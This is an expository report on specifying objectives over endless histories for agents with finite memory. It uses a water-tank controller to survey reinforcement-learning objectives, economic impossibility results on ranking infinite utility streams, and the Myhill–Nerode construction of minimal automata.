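# Specifying objectives over all future times for agents with finitely many states

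## What is an objective over all future times?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The textbook section *Agent Design Space* gives examples ranging from thermostats to companies. An *objective* is a rule that scores or ranks the courses of events an agent might bring about, and so ranks the ways it could act. A chess program plays until the game is over, so its objective only has to rank finished games. Many agents have no such natural end. A thermostat runs until somebody removes it, and usually nobody has decided when that will be. An objective for an agent like this has to rank courses of events that never stop, even though the agent has limited memory and can tell only finitely many pasts apart.

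Three fields study how to write such objectives down and which of them a limited agent can meet: automata theory (the mathematics of simple abstract machines), the economics of long-run planning, and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards).

### Observing and acting

For example, a controller might manage a water tank. At the start of every hour, a gauge reads either "full" or "low", and the controller then either runs the pump for that hour or leaves it off.

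A *history* is the sequence of observations and actions up to some time, such as full, rest, low, pump, full, pump. Each hour allows four combinations of observation and action, so there are 16 possible histories after two hours and about 281 trillion after a day. An *endless history* is a sequence that continues forever.

A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen or remembers. "Always pump" and "pump only when low" are both policies. A policy may also choose at random or use the whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes the environment as a rule that sets the probability of each possible next observation based on the history so far. The probability of any finite history is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its observations.

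Probabilities that depend on the entire past are hard to work with, so planning research often assumes a *Markov decision process*, an environment with states and actions in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the pump runs, the next reading is full with probability 0.9, whatever the present reading. If the pump is off, a full tank is still full an hour later with probability 0.7, and a low tank stays low. If the first reading is full, the next two are low and then full with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under "always pump" and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 under "pump only when low". Over the long run, the tank is low in 10% of hours under the first policy and 25% under the second.

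Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, note that the Markov property belongs to a model and not to the system. If the real pump were weaker after two low hours in a row, an engineer could make the model Markov again by splitting "low" into two states, "low for one hour" and "low for longer". Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to assumptions that usually come with these models, including that an agent can return to situations it has been in before. In the real world it can't, because its history keeps growing. The tank may read full on both Monday and Tuesday, but Tuesday's reading has a longer history behind it. Bowling and Elelimy therefore start from histories and assume almost nothing about the environment. An objective on histories makes sense under either approach.

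### Scoring endless histories

The most direct definition comes from Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. For them an objective is a function κ that gives a number to every endless sequence of states. The value of a policy π is the average of that number over the sequences $w$ that the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability:

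$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(w)].$$

If every sequence either meets the objective or fails it, κ is 1 for those that meet it and 0 for the rest, and a policy's value is its probability of meeting the objective.

Suppose the objective is that low hours so far never outnumber full hours so far, and the first reading is full. The lead of full hours over low ones then starts at 1, and the controller fails if the lead ever drops to −1. Under "always pump", let x be the chance that the lead ever falls one below its current value. Either the next hour is low, or it is full and the lead must then fall by two, so x = 0.1 + 0.9x². The relevant solution is x = 1/9. The chance of ever falling by two is therefore 1/81, and "always pump" succeeds with probability 80/81, about 98.8%. A similar calculation for "pump only when low" gives 20/21, about 95.2%. The objective therefore ranks "always pump" higher,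 and this ranking depends only on how likely each policy makes each history.

Bowling and colleagues avoid scoring endless histories at all. They begin with a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, and rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some length onward, the histories it produces are always at least as good. This is tidy, but there is a gap in it: if the preference keeps flipping as the histories grow longer, neither policy ranks at least as high as the other. (They describe their rule as just one simple way of handling infinite sequences.)

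Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader notion of an objective. They count anything that ranks all policies, with ties allowed, as a specification of an objective, and they compare 17 ways of writing one. For example, an operator might want at least a 95% chance of keeping the tally right and be indifferent to anything above that, in which case the two pumping policies tie. Subramani and colleagues prove that some threshold rankings of this kind do not come from any score on endless histories. A score that favours good histories also favours making them more probable, even above 95%.

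Ranking policies directly also permits some strange preferences. If a pump never fails and its tank starts full, "always pump" and "pump only when full" produce the same history, because they differ only when the reading is low, which never happens. A direct ranking could still put one above the other. Bowling and colleagues rule this out, and the rest of the discussion follows them. An objective is a rule on histories, and two policies are tied if they produce each history with the same probability.

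### Five objectives for the tank

None of the objectives below refers to the pump, so the readings alone determine whether each one is met. F stands for a full hour and L for a low hour.

| | Objective | An endless history that meets it | An endless history that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tank is never low two hours running | F L F L…, alternating for ever | F L L, then full for ever |
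| 2 | After every low hour the tank is full again, sooner or later | L L L F, repeated for ever | F F F, then low for ever |
| 3 | From some hour on, the tank is always full | A thousand low hours, then full for ever | F L F L…, alternating for ever |
| 4 | The tank is low in at most 1% of hours in the long run | One low hour, then 99 full ones, repeated for ever | F L F L…, alternating for ever |
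| 5 | Low hours so far never outnumber full hours so far | F L F L…, alternating for ever | L, then full for ever |

A tank that is low for the first hour and full forever after meets every objective except the last. Objective 3 implies objectives 2 and 4, but it does not limit how bad the beginning can be.

The share of low hours in objective 4 may never settle to a single value. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a sequence of ones and zeros in runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, whose average so far swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. In a tank with rarer low spells, the share could swing between 0.5% and 2% in the same way, so "at most 1% in the long run" is ambiguous. From here on, this report reads it strictly, to mean that for every figure above 1%, however close, the share so far must eventually stay below that figure.

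### What the specifier has to settle

Of the five objectives, only objective 5 gives the two pumping policies different values, although one policy leaves the tank low two and a half times as often as the other. Under either policy, a low hour follows a low hour with probability 0.1, so two low hours in a row are certain to occur eventually, and both policies have value 0 on objective 1. Both also have value 0 on objectives 3 and 4, and value 1 on objective 2. If it seems wrong that the policies tie on these four objectives, the fault lies in one of three decisions that go into any objective of this kind.

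Specifying an objective includes deciding which histories count as different. Yang and colleagues do this with a labelling function, which maps each state to the few facts that the objective depends on. The five tank objectives label each hour only as full or low, so two histories with the same labels count the same, even if the pump wears out in one and is mostly idle in the other. The labels also need not match what the agent can see. Bowling and colleagues separately treat the case where the designer and the agent observe different things. For example, an engineer who can open the hatch and measure litres may care about differences that no sequence of "full" and "low" readings shows. In their treatment, the designer then has to send the agent a reward signal.

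Specifying an objective also requires deciding how to compare two histories. A yes-or-no objective has only two grades, so histories with 10% and 25% low hours come out equal under objective 4. Scoring a history by its share of low hours would separate them. A tie is also different from having no verdict. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana, and someone who has no way to weigh justice against mercy. An objective that gives no verdict on some pairs of histories leaves the agent without guidance there, whereas a tie means that either will do.

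An objective must also combine good and bad hours at different times. Adding them up works for a finite run, but over endless time both pumping policies collect infinitely many full hours, so comparing totals does not distinguish them. Long-run averages stay finite, but no finite stretch of time affects them. A tank that is low for a thousand years and full ever after has the same average as one that is always full. Average reward therefore cannot distinguish policies that differ only early on, which Subramani and colleagues list among its limits. Discounting, which shrinks the weight of each hour by a constant factor per hour of delay, distinguishes such policies but gives little weight to the far future.

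Hutter gives an example in which indifference between early and late reward leads to a bad policy. An agent may collect a single reward at a time of its choosing, and collecting at step k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k. If the agent will live for exactly m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m. As m grows, these plans approach the policy of waiting forever, which collects nothing, even though the agent could have collected a reward arbitrarily close to 1. So it isn't safe to define an endless objective by taking longer and longer finite ones and assuming that their best policies converge to a good one.

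### Finite, unknown and endless horizons

The *horizon* of an objective or a planner is the number of future steps it takes into account. In *Agent Design Space*, a doctor who has time for one test and one treatment has a finite horizon. A robot that must get to a location without knowing how many steps it will take has an indefinite horizon. The module that keeps a legged robot from falling over has an infinite horizon, because the robot can never stop balancing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies tasks by whether they last a fixed number of steps, end on reaching a final state, or go on forever. It further divides the endless tasks by whether the objective discounts later reward or averages it.

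A fixed horizon is fine if the designer knows the end date, but a made-up date distorts behaviour near it. If the tank controller has a last hour and electricity has any price, it has no reason to pump in that hour, because the benefit would only arrive afterwards. In game theory, the distortion can spread to every round. When two players meet for a fixed number of rounds and each gains by betraying the other, both will betray in the last round. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they betray then too, and so on back to the first round. The game theory text *Reputation and Repeated Games* turns to infinitely repeated games partly because few economies have a known end date, and without a last period this argument fails.

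A horizon can move along with the agent. Chess programs, for example, search a limited number of moves ahead, then do the same on the next move. Hutter shows that this can produce an agent that changes its mind forever. If the agent faces the payment above and looks two steps ahead, it always prefers to wait one step and then collect, so it never collects.

When the end time is unknown, it is better to put the uncertainty into the objective. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that the operators will scrap the tank. Then hour h matters only if the tank is still running, which has probability 0.99 to the power h − 1. This is 100% for the first hour and about 37% for the 101st. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) gives the general result that the expected total reward over an uncertain lifetime equals an infinite sum in which each step's reward is weighted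 by the chance of still running at that step. So a designer who knows that the agent will stop, but not when, ends up with an objective over all future times. The equality requires the stopping time to be independent of what the agent does. Hutter observes that people often let a system run for longer if it performs well, and in that case the weights depend on the policy.

A reasonable objection is that an objective fixed for all time seems wrong for an agent whose goals may change. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on agents that keep learning once they are in use, lists changing goals among the things a deployed agent must cope with, since regulations change and so do the priorities of the people in charge. The objection is right about any particular target, such as the 1% in objective 4. It is less clearly right about objectives in general, because the agent can observe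 its operators' current instructions, and "keep low hours below whatever limit the panel shows" is itself an objective over endless histories. But someone still has to decide in advance how the agent should treat the panel.

### Specifying, checking, pursuing and learning

People can mean at least four things when they ask whether an agent can "have" an objective.

*Specifying* an objective means writing down a rule that determines the score or verdict of every endless history. The five sentences in the table do this, though the fourth does so only under the strict reading. A specification is not guaranteed to be usable.

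*Checking* an objective means reading a history and working out whether it meets the rule. Two low hours in a row prove that objective 1 has failed, but no finite stretch of readings can prove that it has succeeded. No finite stretch can prove success or failure for objective 2, because the tank may still recover or run dry later.

To *pursue* an objective is to act in a way that does well on it, given known probabilities in the environment. This can be easier than checking the objective. For example, "always pump" meets objective 5 with probability 80/81 and needs no memory, whereas checking objective 5 requires keeping a tally that can grow without limit. An objective can also be unachievable for reasons unrelated to the agent. No policy for the tank described above can achieve objective 3, because there is a 10% chance of a low reading every hour even with the pump running.

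*Learning* to meet an objective means finding a good policy by trial, without knowing those chances beforehand. Yang and colleagues prove that for many objectives in temporal logic, a formal language built on words like "always" and "eventually", no learning method can guarantee a nearly best policy after finitely many trials. They illustrate this with environments so simple that anyone who knew the chances would see the best action at once. Researchers also disagree about whether learning should end in a policy. An agent that has mastered Go can stop learning, but *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues for studying learning as endless adaptation. Behdin and colleagues point to Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and collects data for its next update in cycles of one and a half to two hours. An agent like that has no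 final policy, so it can be judged only by its ongoing behaviour.

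## What would a complete specification have to contain?

A complete objective specifies how every pair of endless histories compares. The most literal way to write one down would be a table with a line for each history, which works for very short runs. If we ignore the pump, the gauge can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories in three hours. A yes-or-no objective accepts or rejects each of the eight, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such objectives. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to rank the eight from best to worst without ties, and 545,835 if ties are allowed.

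Ten hours give 1,024 histories and $2^{1024}$ yes-or-no objectives, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these objectives has a description much shorter than its table, which takes 1,024 bits, one per history. There are fewer than $2^{1014}$ strings of under 1,014 bits, so fewer than one objective in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. A table for one week of readings needs about $3.7 \times 10^{50}$ lines, more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

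Even an endless table can't cover all endless histories. Given any numbered list of endless histories, we can construct one that is missing from it by making its reading in hour 1 the opposite of the first history's reading in that hour, its reading in hour 2 the opposite of the second history's, and so on. The new history differs from every history on the list, so the list was incomplete. The set of endless histories is therefore *uncountable*. Descriptions are countable, because each is a finite string of symbols and we can list them all by length and then alphabetically. (Programs are finite strings too, and de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, uses the fact that the natural numbers are enough to index them.) Every endless history has its own objective, "the readings must be exactly these", so there are uncountably many objectives but only countably many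 descriptions, and almost no objective has a description.

This problem is less serious than it sounds, because nobody wants an arbitrary objective. Any objective an engineer can ask for has a description, because she has to describe it to ask for it. But the problem still means that a usable specification has to be a rule, and it's not obvious that there is a rule with the properties she wants.

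### Counting every hour equally

It is natural to want every hour to count the same. Each hour could score 1 if the tank is full and 0 if it is low. Economists call an endless list of such scores a *utility stream*, though they usually score generations rather than hours. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, traces equal treatment to Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey. Ramsey thought that people favour earlier generations only out of "weakness of the imagination". Zame adds that the same mathematics describes a perfectly patient agent, one that does not care what order its payoffs arrive in.

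Economists usually express the idea with two conditions:

- *Finite anonymity*: swapping the scores of two hours leaves a stream exactly as good as before. Repeated swaps extend this to any rearrangement of finitely many hours.
- *Strong Pareto*: if one stream is at least as high as another in every hour and higher in at least one, it is better.

Objectives 2, 3 and 4 for the tank satisfy anonymity. Objective 1 does not, since swapping hours 2 and 3 of F L F L… puts two low hours side by side. Objective 5 also fails because swapping the first two hours of the same history puts the low hours ahead. None of the five satisfies strong Pareto. No yes-or-no objective could, because it has only two grades and strong Pareto requires at least three, with always being full ranked above being low once, and being low once ranked above being low twice.

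If the tank runs for a known number of hours, counting the full ones satisfies both conditions. For endless streams, Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, summarise what economists have found since the 1960s. The earliest result comes from Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*. Suppose that scores can take any value between 0 and 1, like a water level. Then no complete and transitive ranking satisfies both conditions and is also continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the scores never reverse a clear preference. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.)

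Continuity is a technical requirement, but dropping it does not make a numerical score possible. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function assigning a real number to every stream can satisfy both conditions, even if the value at each time can only be 0 or 1.

To prove this, we number all the fractions between 0 and 1, so that each hour n has its own fraction $q_n$. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the history in which the tank is full in hour n exactly when $q_n$ is less than r. Let B(r) be the same history with one low hour changed to full. By strong Pareto, B(r) scores higher than A(r), so there is a gap between their scores on the number line.

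For any larger number s, the history A(s) is full whenever A(r) is, and in infinitely many other hours too. Swapping hours in B(r) can move its one additional full hour to one of those. By anonymity the swap doesn't change the score of B(r), and by strong Pareto A(s) scores higher than B(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, so the gaps for different real numbers never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so each real number would need a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many real numbers, so the scores cannot exist.

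### A ranking that nobody can program

A ranking can order alternatives without assigning them numbers. In *Equity Among Generations*, Svensson (1980) noted that the objectives economists normally used either favoured the present or left some alternatives unranked. He proved that a complete and transitive ranking with both properties exists.

He starts from an incomplete ranking. One stream is better than another if some rearrangement of finitely many of its hours makes it at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. For example, a tank that is low only in hour 5 beats a tank that is low in hours 1 and 2, because swapping hours 1 and 5 leaves the first tank low only in hour 1. But most pairs remain unranked. F L F L… and L F L F… are each higher than the other in infinitely many hours, and no finite rearrangement can change that. If coin tosses generate two histories, the chance that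 the first is at least as high as the second in every hour is 3/4 for one hour, about 0.1% for a day and zero over all future hours. The chance is still zero if finite rearrangements are allowed, because there are only countably many of them and each has probability zero of working.

Svensson then ranks the remaining pairs by taking an unranked pair, deciding which stream is better, adding every ranking that transitivity implies, and repeating. This is easy with finitely many streams, but with uncountably many it needs the *axiom of choice*, the assumption that one member can be picked from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. Hermann Weyl compared existence proofs of this kind, which don't construct the object they prove exists, to news of a treasure without its location.

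Zame showed that even a cleverer proof could not reveal the location. Suppose that a ranking satisfies both conditions and is *measurable*, meaning that if coin tosses generate two histories, the probability that the ranking puts the first above the second is well defined.

1. Rearranging finitely many hours of either history never changes the verdict. By a standard result, the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, this probability must then be 0 or 1.
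2. By symmetry, the probability that the second history comes out above the first is the same. They can't both be 1, so both are 0, and two random histories tie with probability 1.
3. Some particular history h therefore ties with almost every history.
4. Take a random history and flip its reading in hour 1. The flipped history is just as random as the original, so it almost certainly ties with h too.
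5. The original and the flipped history then tie with each other. But they differ only in hour 1, when one is full and the other low, so strong Pareto requires a strict preference.

So the ranking cannot be measurable, which is why nobody can program it. A program that has to stop and answer fails for an even simpler reason. If two tanks are always low, it must report a tie after reading finitely many hours, and it would wrongly report the same tie if one of the tanks were full from the next hour on. Another kind of program can read forever and revise its answer, as long as it eventually settles. But its answer after any given hour depends on finitely many readings and so is measurable. The answer it settles on is then measurable too, which Zame's argument rules out.

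Nearly all of economics and classical analysis needs only *dependent choice*, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that allows an endless series of choices made one after another. Zame concluded that dependent choice and the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that a ranking of this kind exists. Zame also concluded that, even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a definition of a ranking and prove that it satisfies both conditions.

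Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modified Svensson's construction to obtain a ranking with equal treatment that has a strict preference in almost every pair of streams. This disproves another of Zame's claims, that any such ranking must leave almost all pairs without a strict preference. The error doesn't affect the proof above, because the faulty step is valid for measurable rankings.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion from a weaker form of Pareto, which only requires that a stream count as better when it is higher in infinitely many hours and lower in none. Suppose one tank is full while another is low, and they swap at each hour on a fixed endless list. If the ranking puts the second tank above the first, removing the first hour from the list reverses their roles from the next changeover on, and the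 ranking no longer puts the second tank above the first. Lauwers shows that if the ranking doesn't put the second tank above the first, removing other hours makes it do so. So however much one thins the list, one can thin it further and change the result. The lists for which the ranking puts the second tank above the first form a non-Ramsey set, and dependent choice isn't enough to prove that such sets exist.

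### Asking for a weaker Pareto condition

There is an explicit score for streams if one stream has to count as better than another only when it is higher in *every* hour. Lauwers gives the example of the lowest hourly score in the stream, for hourly scores that are multiples of some fixed unit. For the tank, this gives 1 to the history that is always full and 0 to every other history, so it doesn't help a controller whose pump sometimes fails.

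A better compromise is Petri's explicit score for streams with finitely many levels, reported in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020). It satisfies a condition called lower asymptotic Pareto, under which an improvement has to raise the score only if the share of hours it affects eventually stays above some positive level. For the tank, the score can be the lowest value that the share of full hours so far keeps returning to, however long one waits. In Hutter's sequence, where the share swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever, this value is 1/3. If the share of hours an improvement affects eventually stays at or above 2%, the score rises by at least two percentage points. Objective 4, read strictly, is the requirement that this score be at least 99%.

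It is hard to require much more. Suppose an improvement must also count when the share of hours it affects repeatedly rises above some positive value without staying there. Then no anonymous score exists even for two levels, according to *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026). Any finite stretch, including the thousand low years in the previous section, still has no effect on the long-run share.

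### The overtaking rule

Some easily stated rules satisfy both anonymity and strong Pareto but don't rank every pair of streams. The best known is the *overtaking rule*, under which one stream ranks at least as high as another if, from some time on, its running total of hourly scores is always at least as high. The streams tie if their totals are equal from some time on.

Suppose one tank is low for the first 1,000 hours and then full forever, while another is low in every hundredth hour. For years, the first tank has the higher total of low hours. Both totals reach 1,000 at hour 100,000, and from hour 100,100 on, the second tank's total is higher. The overtaking rule therefore prefers the first tank, although objective 4 accepts both.

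The rule also distinguishes between the two pumping policies, which are tied under four of the five tank objectives. If one tank runs under "always pump" and another under "pump only when low", the first gains about 0.15 full hours per hour on the second, on average. With probability 1, the first tank eventually takes a lead that it never loses.

Now compare these two streams:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
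|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second stream | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead of the first | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The pattern repeats forever, so the first stream is ahead in hours 1, 5, 9 and so on, and behind in hours 3, 7, 11 and so on. Neither total stays at least as high as the other, so under the rule neither stream ranks above the other, and they aren't tied either. If coin tosses generate both streams, the lead switches back and forth forever with probability 1. The rule that Bowling and colleagues use to rank policies has the same kind of gap.

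A specification can't treat every unranked pair as a tie. Let stream X repeat the eight hours F F L L L L F F, and let Y be its opposite. The lead of X over Y runs 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0 and repeats, so the rule doesn't rank them. Let X⁺ be X with only its third hour changed to full. From hour 3 on, the lead of X⁺ over Y is one higher than X's was, but it still falls to −1 every eight hours, so X⁺ and Y are also unranked. An agent that treats both pairs as ties would be willing to exchange X⁺ for Y and then Y for X, which would leave it with a plainly worse stream than it started with.

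Lauwers discusses a stronger form of anonymity that works well for repeating patterns. It allows rearranging the hours within every block of a fixed length, for infinitely many blocks at once. Within each block of four hours, the streams in the table contain the same scores in a different order, so they tie. X and Y tie for the same reason with blocks of eight, and X⁺ ranks above both. In effect, one compares the totals only at the end of each block. This method fails if the runs keep getting longer. With runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, each stream leads for longer and longer spells, which no fixed block length averages out.

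Lauwers also describes a way to complete the rule. For every set of hours, one would decide whether that set or the hours outside it are decisive, and then prefer the stream that is ahead in a decisive set. The decisions must be consistent with each other, and no finite set can be decisive. Mathematicians call such a system a free ultrafilter. This rule settles every comparison, but proving that a free ultrafilter exists again takes more than dependent choice, and nobody can construct one.

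*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) proved that no real-valued score preserves the overtaking criterion, even if the pairs of streams it can't compare are left unranked.

### When the average score does not exist

A designer who weakens one of the conditions can give every infinite history a numerical score. But a policy's value is its average score, and that average may not exist.

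Suppose the score is the number of full hours before the first low one, or 0 if the tank is never low. The controller does not know how long its pump will last. With probability 1/2 the tank stays full for 2 hours before the pump breaks, with probability 1/4 for 4 hours, with probability 1/8 for 8 hours, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average score, so the average is infinite. If the pump breaks on this schedule whatever the controller does, every policy has the same infinite value.

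De Blanc proved that, for a very broad class of agents, the expected score of every policy is either infinite or undefined. He assumes that the agent gives positive probability to every environment a program could simulate, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. He also assumes that the score has no upper bound, and that for any level, a program can find the beginning of a history that guarantees a score above it.

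The proof uses environments whose scores grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. Any function that a program can compute falls below B(n) for infinitely many n, because B(n) includes the outputs of more powerful programs as n grows. For each n, an environment with a short description built from one of the first n programs gives a score of at least B(n). A program can compute a lower bound on that environment's probability, so B(n) exceeds 1 divided by the probability for infinitely many n. Each time it does, the environment adds at least 1 to the average. If the score is also unbounded below in the same sense, the average is undefined.

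De Blanc thought it might be implausible to assume that the score depends only on what the agent perceives, which he likened to caring about one's perception of one's family and not about the family. That assumption is harmless for the tank, since its objectives are about readings. The other assumptions matter more. The average always exists for a measurable score with an upper and a lower limit, such as a yes-or-no verdict or the long-run share of full hours. Narrowing the range of possible environments can also ensure that the average exists. If the controller knows the pump's probabilities from the previous section and the first reading is full, the troublesome score above averages 10 hours under "always pump".

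### Does a finite universe need only finite sets?

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes defining AI systems with finite sets only, to avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets. He considers finite sets adequate for our finite universe. If the tank is certain to stop by some known hour N, this approach avoids all the problems above. Counting full hours up to N treats all hours equally, satisfies strong Pareto and ranks every pair of histories. The count never exceeds N, so its average always exists.

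His claim that a utility function can express any complete and transitive preferences among outcomes also depends on the restriction to finite sets. Finitely many outcomes can be numbered from worst to best, but no utility function can express Svensson's ranking of endless histories.

But even with a finite end, the designer can't write out a table of every possible history. Ten years of hourly readings allow $2^{87,600}$ histories, a number with more than 26,000 digits. She still needs a rule, and if she doesn't know when the end will come, the rule can't depend on it. Of the two streams compared earlier, the first has more full hours if the tank stops after hour 1, 5 or 9, and the second has more if it stops after hour 3, 7 or 11. So if she knows only that the tank will stop at some point, she can't rank the streams by their full hours, just as she couldn't rank them with the overtaking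 rule.

She can compare the two streams by weighting each hour by the chance that the tank is still running. With the 1% hourly chance of scrapping from the previous section, the first stream is better by about 0.005 expected full hours. If the operators only ever scrap tanks after hour 3 or hour 7, the second is better by a whole hour. Hibbard's restriction removes the paradoxes, but it requires the designer to supply beliefs about the end date.

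### What to give up

| Rule | Finite anonymity | Strong Pareto | Ranks every pair | Numerical score | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-run share of full hours (lowest recurring value) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Svensson's ranking | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A designer who gives up only the numerical score is left with something like Svensson's ranking, which she can't build a controller around. The workable options for a machine are to give up equal treatment of times, completeness or strong Pareto.

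Discounting is the usual way to give up equal treatment, and even a very mild discount gives it up. Zame's examples of equal treatment include a rule that prefers one stream to another if its discounted total is higher for every discount factor close enough to 1. But this rule prefers a tank that is full only in hour 1 to one that is full only in hour 2, because the earlier hour is always worth slightly more.

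If every hour must count the same, the best compromise is probably to compare the long-run shares first and use the overtaking rule only if they are equal. This combination satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, is easy to state, and ranks every pair that overtaking ranks, plus some others. It still doesn't rank the two streams that take turns in the lead, since each has a share of one half, so someone has to specify what the controller should do with such pairs.

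## How do endlessly many histories become a finite set of states?

The number of possible histories of readings doubles every hour, so a controller with limited memory can't have a separate response for each. It has to treat many histories alike from then on, and each class of histories it treats alike is one of its *states*.

Minsky's textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) builds the theory of finite machines on the idea that a machine's past can affect what it does next only through its present condition. If the machine has finitely many possible conditions, its future behaviour can depend only on which of finitely many classes its history belongs to. So we can describe its states without examining its internal workings, by asking which differences between histories ever affect its later behaviour.

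Minsky's setting is idealised, as Shores explains in *The Abstract Machines of Computation Theory* (2009). The machine is a closed box with an input channel and an output channel. Time moves in separate ticks, and at each tick each channel is in one of finitely many conditions. The output may depend on the input at the previous tick but not on the input at the same tick, because no signal crosses a machine instantly. This delay also rules out contradictory machines. If a box always outputs the opposite of its input and its output is connected back to its input, the signal alternates from one tick to the next instead of having to be the opposite of itself.

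The agent's internal mechanism doesn't matter. Minsky proved that for every finite-state machine there is a neural network that simulates it. *Minsky's neural automata* describes this theorem as crucial to connecting neural networks with the theory of computation. Conversely, a network of 20 on-off units has $2^{20}$ possible settings, so it is a finite-state machine with at most about a million states.

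The idea is older than Minsky's book. In 1956, Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. As Calude, Calude and Khoussainov recount in *Deterministic Automata* (1996), the experimenter feeds a finite sequence of inputs into a copy of the machine, watches the outputs, and tries to work out which state it started in. In 1959, Michael Rabin and Dana Scott studied machines that read a finite tape and then answer only yes or no. They built on work by John Myhill and Anil Nerode to characterise the questions such machines can answer.

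### Histories that no continuation separates

Objective 1 requires that the tank is never low two hours running. At any hour, a monitor can check whether this has been true so far. Two finite histories are *equivalent* for this question if adding the same continuation, or sequence of further readings, to both always gives the same answer. The continuation may be empty, so equivalent histories must also have the same answer now.

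We can find the classes by trying short histories first:

1. Call the class of the empty history *clear*. The history F is also clear, because a full hour can't be part of two low hours in a row.
2. The history L is different. If another low hour follows, L becomes L L, which fails, while the empty history becomes L, which is still fine. The continuation L separates the two, so L starts a new class, *warned*.
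3. If a full hour follows L, the history is L F. The old low hour can't combine with any later one, so L F is clear.
4. If a low hour follows L, the objective has failed. The empty continuation separates L L from every clear or warned history, so L L starts the class *failed*.
5. No later reading repairs a failure, so L L F and L L L are in the failed class too.

Now every reading leads from each class to a class that we already have, so the construction is finished:

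| State | Histories in it | Next state if full | Next state if low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No failure, and the latest reading is not low | Clear | Warned |
| Warned | No failure, and the latest reading is low | Clear | Failed |
| Failed | Two low hours in a row at some point | Failed | Failed |

This table is a finite automaton that starts in the clear state and outputs yes in the clear and warned states. Of the 1,024 possible histories after ten hours, 89 are clear, 55 are warned and 880 have failed.

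The *Myhill–Nerode theorem* generalises this construction. A finite automaton can answer a yes-or-no question about finite histories exactly when the histories fall into finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

To prove it, first suppose that an automaton with n states answers the question. If two histories lead to the same state, any continuation takes both through the same further states and so to the same answer. The two histories are therefore equivalent, so there are at most n classes.

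Now suppose there are finitely many classes, and use them as the states. We have to show that the next class depends only on the current class and the next reading. Let u and v be equivalent histories, and suppose some continuation w separates uF from vF. Then Fw separates u from v, which contradicts their equivalence. So uF and vF are equivalent, and the same argument works for uL and vL. The transitions between classes are therefore well defined, and the automaton's answer in each class is the one shared by all histories in it.

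A smallest automaton has exactly one state per class, so any two smallest automata differ only in the names of their states. Calude and colleagues prove a similar result for machines without a fixed starting state, using only the machines' outputs.

### Merging redundant states

Programmers rarely start with the smallest machine. Suppose someone writes a monitor that stores the last two readings until there is a failure, and afterwards stores only the latest reading. It has six states:

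| State | Next state if full | Next state if low | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Full, full | Full, low | Fine |
| Full, full | Full, full | Full, low | Fine |
| Full, low | Low, full | Failed, now low | Fine |
| Low, full | Full, full | Full, low | Fine |
| Failed, now full | Failed, now full | Failed, now low | Failed |
| Failed, now low | Failed, now full | Failed, now low | Failed |

To simplify it, we start by grouping the states by output, which gives four "fine" states and two "failed" ones. Then we split any group whose members move to different groups on the same reading. A low reading takes "full, low" to the failed group but leaves the other three fine states in the fine group, so "full, low" gets a group of its own. Nothing else splits, because the other three fine states move to the same group on each reading and the two failed states never leave theirs. This leaves three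 groups, which are the clear, warned and failed states from before.

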